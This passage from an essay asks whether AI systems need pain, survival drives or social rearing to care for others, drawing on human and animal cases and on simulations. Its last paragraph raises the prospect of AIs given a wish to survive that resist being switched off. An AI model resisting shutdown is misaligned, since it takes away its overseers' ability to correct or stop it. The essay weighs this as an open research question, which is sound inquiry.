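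Experience alone will probably not be enough for an AI to develop morally and socially. The AI Horizons Institute proposes to raise an AI in a social environment, with existing language models as surrogate parents. It cites monkeys that could not interact with other monkeys after being reared in isolation, and orphans who had lasting social difficulties even after adoption. These studies show that children and monkeys need company, but not that company would be enough for a system without their drives. Byrnes points out that people who raise chimpanzees or wolves as members of the family sometimes get badly hurt. A child who responds to kindness by becoming kind does so because of something in her that somebody would have to design into an AI.

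How much of this applies to language models is uncertain. Byrnes expects future AI to resemble the brain more closely than language models do. An Asterisk essay about his work notes that developers do not train language models in this way, and that if they turn out to be sufficient, his account of the brain has little to offer AI safety. His warning about the human range would still apply, since a language model is further outside that range than the AI he has in mind.

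### What designers can take from the cases

There is little reason to give a machine pain so that it can understand pain. Danziger's patients learned most of what they needed from words and from other people's reactions, and a language model has far more words to learn from. Artificial pain would also raise a moral problem. Asada accepts that a robot able to feel pain would be owed moral consideration, so engineers might be creating something that suffers in order to teach it what it could learn more easily from words.

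Designers should not assume that an AI that understands others' needs will care about them. The main evidence is Yoshida and Man's simulations, in which agents that could see a partner's need ignored it. The human cases are consistent with this but add little, since nearly everyone in them had ordinary inborn drives. Something besides understanding has to make a system act on another's distress, whether a copied drive, a reward that includes other people's welfare, or training on human judgements. The cases do not show which of these would be reliable.

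The cases also suggest which people an artificial carer might fail. Suppose a care robot trained on people with typical bodies reads distress from faces and tries to reduce it. If a woman who cannot feel pain walks across the room on a broken ankle, the robot sees a calm face and does nothing. It also does nothing when a man with Möbius syndrome is frightened, because his face looks calm too. The robot could be sincerely concerned, in whatever sense a robot can be, and still neglect both of them. It would do better to look for injuries as well as signs of distress, and to ask people how they feel.

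No human case can test whether concern for others requires having something of one's own at stake, so the question remains open. A simulation could begin to test it by comparing agents rewarded for both their own condition and a partner's with agents rewarded only for the partner's. If the second group helped as dependably when circumstances changed, designers would have less reason to give an AI a wish to survive. If it helped less dependably, advocates of vulnerable machines would have their first direct evidence, and it would be harder to avoid building AIs that resist being switched off.
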